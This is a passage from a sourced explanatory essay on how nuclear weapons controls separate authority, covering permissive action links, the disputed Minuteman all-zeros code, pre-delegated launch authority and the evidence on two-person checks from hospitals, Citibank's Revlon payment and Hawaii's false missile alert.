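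This kind of mistake can happen with piloted aircraft. An American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the preliminary assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). Central Command is still investigating that incident too.

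## How do nuclear weapon locks work, and when were they left open?

The sailors on the *Saratoga* had everything they needed to fire, so the officers' control depended on the sailors understanding their orders. A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a crew from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, which someone else can keep. American engineers developed PALs around 1960. Before then, the government relied mostly on keeping the weapons away from the people who would use them.

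*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces that practice to President Truman. In July 1948 he refused to move the country's atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. He told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who had a bomb could detonate it.

### A sentry on the runway

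Physical custody stopped working as a control on the use of nuclear weapons once the United States spread them around Europe and kept them ready for immediate use. Some of the bombs were on NATO allies' aircraft, even though American law still required the United States to keep possession of them. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases to see how the arrangement worked.

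The details of the trip are hazy, but one scene from Germany is well known. A German pilot sat in an aircraft that was loaded with operational nuclear weapons and ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When one of the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

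The sentry had an authority separate from the pilot's, but it depended on how well he could shoot. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, called arrangements of this kind "just a token custody on our part". He worried about sabotage and espionage in the less stable allied countries, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers would seize the weapons.

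President Kennedy had similar doubts. According to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending them to allies until plans for PALs were under way.

### Kennedy's order

Kennedy gave the order in *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (6 June 1962), usually known as NSAM-160. He attached a memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had asked what the locks were supposed to achieve.

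Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before: stopping a single deranged person, satisfying the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing unauthorized use by allied or American forces during a crisis or a battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought that existing precautions already met the first aim at least in part, and that fully meeting the last would require further development. The available equipment left "something to be desired", but he judged it good enough to start installing.

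He also gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, and would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. The widest covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by American forces and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters, and would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the widest, so the locks would restrain American units as well as allied ones. The following March, the National Security Council memorandum *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the programme ahead of other work.

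The order did not settle who would hold the codes. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them, down to the American custodian with the weapon. If the custodian had the code, he wrote, the weapon would return to the readiness and control it had without a lock. He meant this to reassure people who feared delay. He slightly understated the lock's value, because a pilot who took off without the custodian's code could not arm the bomb, though the lock would not restrain the custodian.

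### Why the military resisted, and why it came round

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. He was much less keen on locking weapons that only Americans held. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a rushed device. He expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops left with unusable weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

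Holifield's committee had pushed for the locks, but by then it shared some of this concern. Holifield thought the administration had gone further than the committee intended, particularly with weapons on American ships, where a lock might cause delay for no benefit. The committee also had reason to worry about communications, because it had found that staff at one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

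Wiesner had a good answer to the communications objection, which was that a headquarters could send the code wherever it could send an order to fire. Presumably it had to be able to send that order to have any control at all. A unit that can't receive the code can't receive the order either, so the lock prevents legitimate use only if the unit has permission to fire without an order. Some commanders had such permission in 1962.

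In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists among the reasons for opposition to the locks a fear that they would make weapons less reliable and resentment at the idea that American forces could not be trusted. He reports that the generals accepted the locks because locked weapons could be placed nearer the front. Soviet troops might capture and use an unlocked battlefield weapon close to the border. The locks restricted what a unit could do with each weapon, but they let commanders spread the weapons more widely, which also made them harder to destroy in one attack.

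### The principles of the lock

The details of how PALs work are secret, and after a long search of the public record, Bellovin concluded that he still knew nothing definite. But the open literature is fairly consistent about the principles.

A PAL interrupts the arming of the weapon, which must happen before any nuclear detonation. Bellovin's lesson for computer security is to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. A lock on the arming process goes wherever the weapon goes and applies to whoever has it, while a lock on the storage bunker's door protects the weapon only while it is inside. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, except that the lock checks for a code rather than a particular person.

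Designers built the later locks deep into the weapon itself instead of attaching them to it. The design relies on keeping the code secret rather than the mechanism, so knowing how a lock works should not reveal what opens it. The people responsible can keep the code away from the weapon and change it.

Later PALs also disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes or tampers with it, and it must then go back to the factory. A failed intrusion therefore leaves even the owner unable to use the weapon. This is a drawback for a military that may need it within minutes, and it shows that the designers of these features prioritized preventing unauthorized use.

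Public descriptions divide PALs into categories, with no Category E.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Early combination locks | 3 digits, later more | Mechanical; later versions let two people each hold part of the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch, used on missiles |
| Category B | 4 digits | Crew could enter the code from an aircraft cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
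| Category C | 6 digits | Limited tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Repeated wrong codes disable the weapon |

Four digits allow 10,000 codes, six allow a million and twelve allow a trillion. The limit on tries matters at least as much as the length. Suppose a lock allowed five guesses (the real number is not public). Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 2,000 chance against four digits, 1 in 200,000 against six and 1 in 200 billion against twelve. Without a limit, someone could try every four-digit code, the same weakness that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about in four-letter passwords.

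Length and limits protect only against people who don't know the code. Category D matters more for the separation of authority because its locks could respond to several codes. A headquarters could unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the others locked, so it could use the code to control how much it permitted as well as whether it permitted anything.

### The code and the order

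The codes that an American president carries authenticate an order to use nuclear weapons by proving who is giving it, but they are not the enabling codes that unlock the weapons. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a laminated card, nicknamed the biscuit, that the president or a military aide keeps close by. An officer at the Pentagon reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from the card.

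According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes for enabling and launching Minuteman III missiles. The president can therefore order a strike without personally being able to unlock a weapon, and the people who manage the codes have no authority to order one.

A crew that has been ordered to use a nuclear weapon cannot do so without the code. If it has the code but no order, only rules, training and other people restrain it. On bombers, the unlocking and the order can come at different times. The B-1s that stood on alert with nuclear weapons had their PALs unlocked before take-off. Some aircraft let the crew operate the PALs from the cockpit, but the B-1 lacked this feature, apparently to save money. A separate coded switch still kept the crew from using the weapons until an authorization code arrived.

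Missiles have a similar arrangement. Blair and colleagues explain that technicians unlock the PALs on missile warheads before fitting them, since those locks mainly protect warheads in storage and transit. Once a missile is in its silo, the crew needs a different code to unlock the launch system before they can launch it. People often call both locks PALs, but the long argument about the Minuteman missiles concerns the launch-system lock.

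### Two links, one for intent and one for flight

Unlike a PAL, the stronglinks described earlier protect against accidents such as a crash or a fire. In 1961 a B-52 carrying two large nuclear weapons crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident bypassed all but one of the safety mechanisms on one of the weapons.

Engineers later settled on a design with two stronglinks. A barrier that keeps out electrical energy encloses the parts that could set off the weapon. Arming power can pass through the barrier only at the stronglinks, and both must close before the weapon can be armed. The first closes when it receives a signal of human intent, a pattern that a person must deliberately supply. The second closes when sensors detect the conditions of a proper flight, such as a missile's long acceleration. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire, which disables the weapon before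 the barrier gives way.

The intent signal has 24 elements, each with two possible values, which allows 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) patterns. Engineers concluded that a keyboard was a poor way to enter it, partly because people can't reliably type 24 elements.

Tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that a single stronglink fails in fewer than one accident in 1,000. Two together meet the limit of one in a million, but only if they fail independently. If 1% of the accidents that defeat the first link also defeated the second for the same reason, both would fail in about 11 accidents in a million. Using two different kinds of signal makes a shared cause less likely, because a crash that imitated a person's deliberate signal would probably not also imitate a missile flight.

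The strict limit applies only before the weapon receives its enabling signals, because the intent signal closes the first link and leaves only the flight link to protect the weapon in a crash. The chance of failure is then closer to 1 in 1,000.

The intent link detects that someone means to arm the weapon, but it doesn't check whether that person is authorized. A weapon with perfect stronglinks and no permissive action link (PAL) would be safe in a fire, but any officer, thief or ally who knew the procedure could arm it.

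### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, not the Minuteman missiles that the Air Force was beginning to install in U.S. silos. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for those missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. The Minuteman force did get a launch-enabling system with an eight-digit code, but whether the code kept anyone out is disputed.

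Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later founded Global Zero, a movement to eliminate nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounted asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, what he had believed about the locks on these missiles. The essay's central charge was that the Air Force had set the code for the locks to 00000000 everywhere because it worried more about obstacles to a quick launch than about an unauthorized one.

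The claim spread widely in the press about ten years later, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon answered that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who had written a history of nuclear accidents, also looked into the claim. He wrote that more than one source had told him the code was all zeros at every Minuteman site, although the Air Force denied it. The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) reproduces the passage.

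Blair (2015) replied to the denial with the Air Force's own documents. A Minuteman technical manual in force from June 1973 has a picture of the panel that supplied the enabling code, with its eight digit wheels all at zero. The manual specified that the wheels would be set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The fifth step in the launch checklist was to turn a switch to "enable", and the checklist did not include entering a code first.

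According to Blair, the manual dated March 1978 contains the first reference to unlock codes in a series of manuals that goes back to 1962. It has a different resting position for the wheels and a new step, 16A, in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch. "Normal conditions" could mean peacetime, with the zeros as a resting position and the real code to be dialled in during a war, but then the earlier launch checklist should also have contained a step for dialling it in.

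The other important document is the official history for 1977 of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force organization that ran the missiles. It describes a programme called Rivet Save, meant to prevent an unauthorized launch while one crew member slept. Strategic Air Command first had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code. It then installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew received an unlock code from outside, in the launch order.

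The history does not give the digits, so it doesn't prove that the old code was 00000000. The evidence for the zeros is the 1973 manual, the missing step in the checklist, Schlosser's sources, and the recollections of Blair and, by his account, thousands of other crew members. That evidence seems strong enough to believe, though Blair was a campaigner with a view to defend. The Air Force's sentence might be true in a narrow sense, for example if no crew ever used that code to enable a missile for a wartime launch, but nobody had claimed that a crew did this.

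The code's digits mattered less than where it was kept. If the code had been a random number on a card in the launch centre's safe, the crew could still have enabled the missiles without help from anyone outside. By Strategic Air Command's own account, the code was in the launch centre until the 1977 programme removed it. A random number would have been slightly harder for an outsider to guess than zeros, but the crews were the people with access to the panel.

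The launch procedure still required more than one person, and other crews had ways to block a launch. But these people all did the same job, and until 1977 no separate authority controlled arming through a technical lock.

Blair accuses the Air Force of misleading Congress, because its reply said the procedure with an outside code was in place during the 1970s but did not mention that it began in 1977. He also quotes a crew manual from 1962, when, according to Schlosser, the Air Force was calling Minuteman's safety perfect. The manual warned that after one kind of alarm, about half the conditions for a launch were already met and one more error or malfunction could start a countdown. The recommended response would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the crew's remaining option was to have a security team park a truck on top of the silo.

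### After the first authorized launch

The 1977 change kept the code from the crew until the order came, but it did not ensure that the crew would lose the code afterwards. Blair and colleagues argue that the American system is well designed to prevent a launch before the president's first order, but not for the period after it.

If the president orders a limited strike, crews can receive a selective unlock code, which lets them fire particular missiles at particular targets. There are good reasons to send codes for follow-up strikes at the same time, because a missile may fail, a target may survive, or the president may be about to board a helicopter and lose contact. The president may even release a universal code that unlocks every land-based and submarine-based missile, so that commanders can respond to whatever happens next. Blair and colleagues write that after that, a command post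 or a cut-off submarine crew could carry out strikes the president had not ordered.

The universal code opens a mode, whereas a selective code is close to an action gate. The mode is also slow to close, because even if the fighting stops, the old codes keep working until the National Security Agency issues new ones and people install them. In 2020 Blair and colleagues estimated that this often took a full day at a missile base, and that some submarines might need days or weeks just to return to port. The Air Force has since made the annual change of Minuteman codes easier. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* describes crews sending the new codes from their launch centres, so that maintenance teams no longer have to visit every silo. This should help on land, but not with submarines at sea.

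Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can be both flexible enough for a limited nuclear war and tightly locked throughout it, and that the United States should therefore rely less on plans for limited strikes. Codes that expire after a few hours would not solve the problem, because they would fail in the same situation that tempts a president to release extra codes, when communications are down and a further strike is needed.

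### Weapons that had no lock

Installing PALs took much longer than the two years Wiesner had estimated. In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Some commanders on the two sides wanted the weapons. Equipping the remaining weapons with PALs took another two years. In 1981, about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap.

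The Navy resisted locks the longest. Its missile submarines carried no foreign crew members, and an enemy was unlikely to capture one. A submerged submarine is also hard to reach by radio, so Lemnitzer's fear of a weapon that its own crew could not use was most reasonable here. The Navy relied on procedures that involved several keys and much of the crew. This made it difficult for a few people to launch secretly, but everything needed for a launch was on board. Knight-Boyle reports that submarine crews could technically launch without contact with higher authority until 1997, when the Department of Defense finished fitting a coded control device to the missiles.

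The United States offered the Soviet Union PAL technology in 1971, but according to Bellovin the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". The armed forces, the KGB and a political officer each helped control the weapons. This arrangement can separate authority quite effectively, provided that the watchers answer to different superiors.

### Authority given away in advance

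A president can also undo the separation on purpose, by giving commanders permission before a crisis begins. In April 1956 President Eisenhower authorized air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. According to Knight-Boyle, Eisenhower went further in 1959, approving instructions that let certain senior commanders order nuclear strikes in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to try.

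Eisenhower's reason was an acute form of the always/never dilemma. The United States had little warning of an attack and no dependable way of getting an order from the president to the forces, so a strike on Washington might have prevented any response. The instructions had limits, and Eisenhower followed the drafting closely because he worried about giving commanders too much freedom. But the commander would still decide whether the conditions applied.

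In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a major Soviet move and had lost contact with the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair 2014), Kennedy neither signed new letters of authority nor revoked the old ones, because he was reluctant to overrule a general as revered as Eisenhower. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, was sure he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with the president. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Power and used to worry that Power "was not stable".

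While Kennedy was paying for locks in Europe, he left in place a rule that allowed some commanders to act without him. A PAL in Germany could stop a pilot or a mutinous colonel, while the letters gave advance permission to the most senior officers. The two policies still conflict, because a commander with advance permission can use it only if he can also get the codes.

Standing orders in force until 1968 went further. They called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Every adviser at a meeting that October urged President Johnson to change them, and he did. Under the new instructions, commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only. Knight-Boyle reports that later presidents kept narrowing what commanders could do alone. The last known formal delegation, which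 let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions, ended in 1992. A former head of Strategic Command told her that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made delegation less necessary. Much of the record is still classified, so outsiders can't be certain that no similar delegation remains.

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders in a first strike, but its political culture ruled out delegation. Blair writes that it dug deep command bunkers and built a system that automated retaliation. This kept generals from deciding by themselves by moving part of the decision to a machine.

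A president can use a letter to cancel a commander's delegated right to order a strike, but a commander who also has the codes remains able to carry one out until someone collects or changes them. Minuteman crews before 1977 were in much the same position, since they had no right to launch on their own but had the enabling code in front of them. A coded lock, however long its code, separates arming authority from a crew only while someone other than the crew holds the code.

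## Does requiring two people make a gate safer?

A genuine launch order includes the unlock code, so the code lock no longer restrains a Minuteman crew once the order arrives. The crew must still follow a two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to act together. Banks apply such rules to large payments, hospitals apply them to dangerous drugs, and EU law requires one for certain biometric matches. A second person should, in theory, catch most of the errors the first one misses, but the actual gain can be large or close to nothing, depending mainly on whether the second person could have reached a different answer.

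### From the order to the launch

Two officers, a commander and a deputy, staff each Minuteman launch centre. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) requires both officers to authenticate an order before they enable or launch anything. A safe in the centre holds sealed envelopes, called authenticators, that contain a verification code. The safe has two locks and each officer can open only one, so they must open it together. They then compare the code in the order with the code in the envelope.

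After enabling the missiles, the officers turn their keys. Traditionally, each officer has one key, and the two slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. Wiese describes a version with one key and three switches that the crew must turn all at once, which presumably takes all four of their hands.

This sends a single launch vote, and a second crew in another launch centre must also authenticate the order and vote. A crew that sees signs of an enable or launch command but has no authenticated order must immediately try to block the command.

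The 1996 rules set a minimum delay on single votes, either 30 minutes or six hours depending on the missile system, so that other centres have time to notice the vote and block it. This implies that an unblocked vote would eventually take effect. That makes sense for a force that has to work after an attack has destroyed most of its launch centres, but it means that protection against a rogue crew depends on another crew that is watching and still connected.

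The rules therefore require that at least two centres can monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one can, the Air Force must either make the missile safe by hand or put that centre under special restrictions, which normally let it block a launch but not order one.

### The same job or different powers

The two officers in a launch centre have the same training and read the same message. The people who prepare the codes have a different power, and the Air Force tries to keep them apart from the launch officers. It forbids any individual or courier team from simultaneously holding the codes that together would reveal what a launch requires. Someone who has seen a certain code-check number for a silo may not enter that silo until the missile's computer has calculated the number and someone has verified it.

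People often use "two-person control" to mean either two officers doing the same job or a separate person holding the code, although the two arrangements catch different mistakes. Two officers working together can notice when one of them has misread a message, which a code-holder is too far away to do. But if both officers agree to do something wrong, a separate code-holder can still stop them.

The second launch crew falls somewhere between the two. It does the same job and relies on the same order, but it works in a different place, so one intruder can't threaten both crews at once.

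An organization can easily mistake duplicating a job for separating powers. If a clerk enters a payment and a treasurer decides whether to release the money, the treasurer has a distinct power. But if the treasurer looks only at the clerk's form before signing it, the treasurer is in effect repeating the clerk's job.

### Harold Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown with the Air Force's rescue service in Vietnam, was training to join a Minuteman missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and discharged him in 1975 for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". At his board of inquiry, the Air Force argued that an officer who carries out a launch order doesn't need to know whether it is lawful, and Hering answered that he did need to know, because he was a human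 being.

A launch crew can confirm that an order is authentic, but the launch procedure has no step for judging whether the order is wise. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about hospital medication, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources and distinguishes it from critical thinking. Two nurses can confirm that a label matches a prescription even if the doctor prescribed ten times the right dose. Similarly, a second launch crew repeats the first crew's comparison and gets the same result.

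The Air Force had a serious argument that officers underground know very little about the crisis behind a launch order, and that a deterrent might not work when needed if it depends on each of them agreeing with the president. A general later said Hering had attached his own conditions to turning the keys. Hering denied this and said he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience. He said he had assumed there were checks on the president's decision and wanted to know what they were.

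The president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch. The Air Force also chooses its crews so that they won't act as a check on that decision. According to Wiese, its screening programme removes people who are more likely to launch without an order and people who are less likely to turn their keys when ordered. If a crew refused anyway, other crews could cast the launch votes. Requiring four officers therefore gives good protection against a forged order, but almost none against a valid order from someone who shouldn't be giving it. Stopping such an order would require a second person to agree to the president's decision, which is roughly what Davis proposed for first use.

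### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%.

Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors, and a fifth of those misses have a cause that affects both people, such as a misleading label. Both checkers then miss the same 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of errors. Each also misses 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% for reasons that don't affect the other, and these misses coincide for 0.08² = 0.64% of errors. Together, the pair misses about 2.6% of errors, more than twice the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

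The table extends the calculation to three checkers and to other shares.

| Share of misses with a common cause | One checker misses | Two miss | Three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 10% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Half | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the checkers' misses are independent, adding a third person cuts the miss rate by a factor of ten. If a fifth of the misses share a cause, a third person makes little difference, and no number of people can bring the rate below 2%. Fixing the label would be better than adding more people.

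*Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organization, makes a similar distinction. Some errors come from one person's thinking, such as a slip in arithmetic, and a second person rarely makes the same one. Others come from the surroundings, such as confusing packaging or an unclear display. A second person is less likely to catch those, even when working independently, because the same packaging or display can mislead them too.

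### Sagan's objection

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged Congress to add guards at nuclear power plants and weapons facilities. The political scientist Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three main reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

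Common-mode error (also called common-cause error) can be worse for guards than a shared blind spot. Each new guard also gets access to the site, so one who is working with the attackers may defeat all the others. Shirking means that people make less effort when they expect someone else to catch what they miss. Overcompensation happens when an organization becomes overconfident in its safety and takes more risks. Ghaffarzadegan's simple simulation of a site that keeps adding guards supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that the logic is consistent, but not how common the problem is.

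Sagan's argument applies less strongly to a gate that needs two approvals. Either person can stop an action, so adding a second person lets more errors through only if someone becomes less careful. If one careful person misses 10% of errors, two people working independently would do worse only if each missed more than about 32%, because 0.32² is about 0.1. If a fifth of their misses share a cause, that threshold falls to about 27%. Shirking is therefore more likely to waste the second person's time than to make the gate less safe.

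### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals can measure how much people relax when they share a check, because nurses give many doses and often have to check them in pairs. ISMP reports that independent double checks have caught up to 95% of errors, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. Two of the studies behind that figure looked at pharmacies, where conditions may be better than on a ward.

Trials with nurses have found smaller gains. AHRQ PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) summarizes an American trial in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses worked through a simulated case with planted errors. Only 33% of the pairs that double-checked noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those that single-checked. For a wrong vial, all of the double-checking pairs noticed the error, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. Comparing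 a vial with an order is a simple check, while the dose error required the nurses to question an order based on the patient's weight.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial that tested independence directly. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave 1,160 doses, some with planted errors. They worked under two conditions in random order, with either one nurse checking each dose or two nurses checking it separately. The last column of the table shows what two fully independent checkers would have caught, calculated from the single-check rate.

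| Nurses | Caught by a single check | Caught by a double check | Expected if fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second check produced about half the gain expected if the two checks were independent. Experienced nurses came close to the full expected gain. Nurses with under five years' experience did slightly worse in pairs than alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

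Common causes could explain part of the shortfall, since some planted errors may have been hard for everyone to spot. But there was also evidence of shirking, as early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when single-checking than when they were the first of two checkers. The sample was fairly small even before it was split by experience, so the exact figures could easily change in another trial. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

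On a real ward, nurses seldom check independently at all. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes an earlier study in which observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,100 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses did one for 36. In nearly all the other cases one nurse told the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug. The observers found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. (They counted any departure from the order, the instructions or hospital policy, so most errors were presumably minor.)

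This is good evidence that the usual kind of double check did little to reduce errors in that hospital. There were almost no independent checks to study, so we can't conclude much about them. Where the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for doses they didn't. The nurses may have known when they needed help, but they also tended to ask for a second check when they weren't doing several tasks at once, which might have reduced errors anyway.

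Earlier research on double-checking medicines is mixed. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One showed a significant reduction in errors, one showed none, and one measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking rule. A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The rate with double checks was almost 30% lower, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines.

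*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists understandable reasons why nurses cut the check short, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and junior nurses' reluctance to challenge senior ones. At one British hospital in the review, nurses followed most steps of the procedure more than 90% of the time, but they independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, even though an independent check would probably help most at that step.

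Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. That is reassuring, but a single unit might not reveal a small increase in rare, fatal mistakes. ISMP would keep the checks for a few tasks that carry the greatest risk. Both she and ISMP accept that checks become a ritual when everything requires one. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is the protocol for a planned British feasibility study of removing unnecessary checks.

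In a hospital, telling the second person what to check can matter more than having a second person. In a simulation that ISMP cites, second nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors. When the checklist specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80%.

### Three approvers at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank was handling loans for the cosmetics company Revlon and had to send lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). It sent about $900 million instead, because it also repaid the principal of a loan that wasn't due for three years.

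The bank's software, Flexcube, required staff to process the principal along with the interest, so they were supposed to direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan* describes a screen entry that clearly sent "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account. But Flexcube sent payments outside the bank by default, and Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the staff had not properly overridden that default.

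Three people were responsible for the payment under what Citibank called its "six-eye" procedure. A maker entered the details, a checker verified them and an approver did a final review. According to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, none of them noticed the error, which Citibank discovered the next day. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a federal court at first ruled that they could keep it, but that decision was later overturned.

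If each of the three had independently missed one such error in ten, all three would have missed one in a thousand. But the screen appeared to confirm what they intended, so an approver who shared the maker's understanding of the software had no reason to object. ISMP warns about this kind of error, which comes from the surroundings. The approver had the final say but, as far as the published accounts show, no separate source of information. Someone who looked only at the total about to leave the bank and compared it with $7.8 million would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

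One disaster is enough to show that a bank can require three approvals and still have something close to one check. It can't show how often six-eye approval works, because the payments that the process corrected never reached a court.

### One click in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the public of an incoming ballistic missile. Requiring a second person would probably have helped. Wiley (2018) gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) an early account of the incident in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

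A night-shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift took over. The day supervisor misunderstood whom the drill was for and was not in position to oversee it. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift's warning officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill."

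Three officers heard the recording. The one at the alert terminal, who later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", chose the template for a live alert. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked yes. At 8:07 the warning went to the state's phones and broadcasters. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same systems.

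The software used the same prompt for tests and live alerts and did not show the message again. A clearer prompt would have helped someone who had picked the wrong template by accident, but it would have done little for someone who thought the missile was real. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* says the FCC concluded that this officer did think so. Because the same person responds to a confirmation prompt, it can catch an accidental selection but not a mistaken belief.

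The agency did not require anyone else to agree. The other officers in the room had understood that it was an exercise, and the FCC testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that sign-off by a second officer would have prevented the alert. That seems right, because only one person misheard the recording, and the others heard the word "exercise". If the recording had left out that word, all three might have believed it, and a second sign-off would have helped much less.

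The agency then began requiring two officers to sign in and validate every alert. It applied the rule to tests as well, which could make the second signature routine. The rule also makes the "always" side of the dilemma harder to satisfy, because a real missile would leave very little time to find a colleague.

### Crews asleep on duty

A two-person rule also depends on both people staying awake through long, dull shifts. Blair, the former launch officer, wrote that Minuteman crews had slept on duty all along, in "blatant violation" of a rule that required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons or the controls. By his account, the Air Force knew about this and ignored it. Blair was a critic of the Air Force, but he had done the job he described.

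When one officer is asleep, the two-person rule still prevents the other from turning both keys, but the sleeping officer can't watch for tampering or an attempt to open the safe. In the years when the enabling code was already in the launch centre, the awake officer then had unsupervised access to most of what a launch required.

Blair says that Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the command let them nap and, to compensate, moved the code out of the launch centre in 1977. This resembles Sagan's overcompensation, because the command used a new safeguard to justify relaxing an old one. The exchange was probably still a good one, because if the crews were already sleeping on duty, allowing it removed no real protection, and the new lock worked while they slept.

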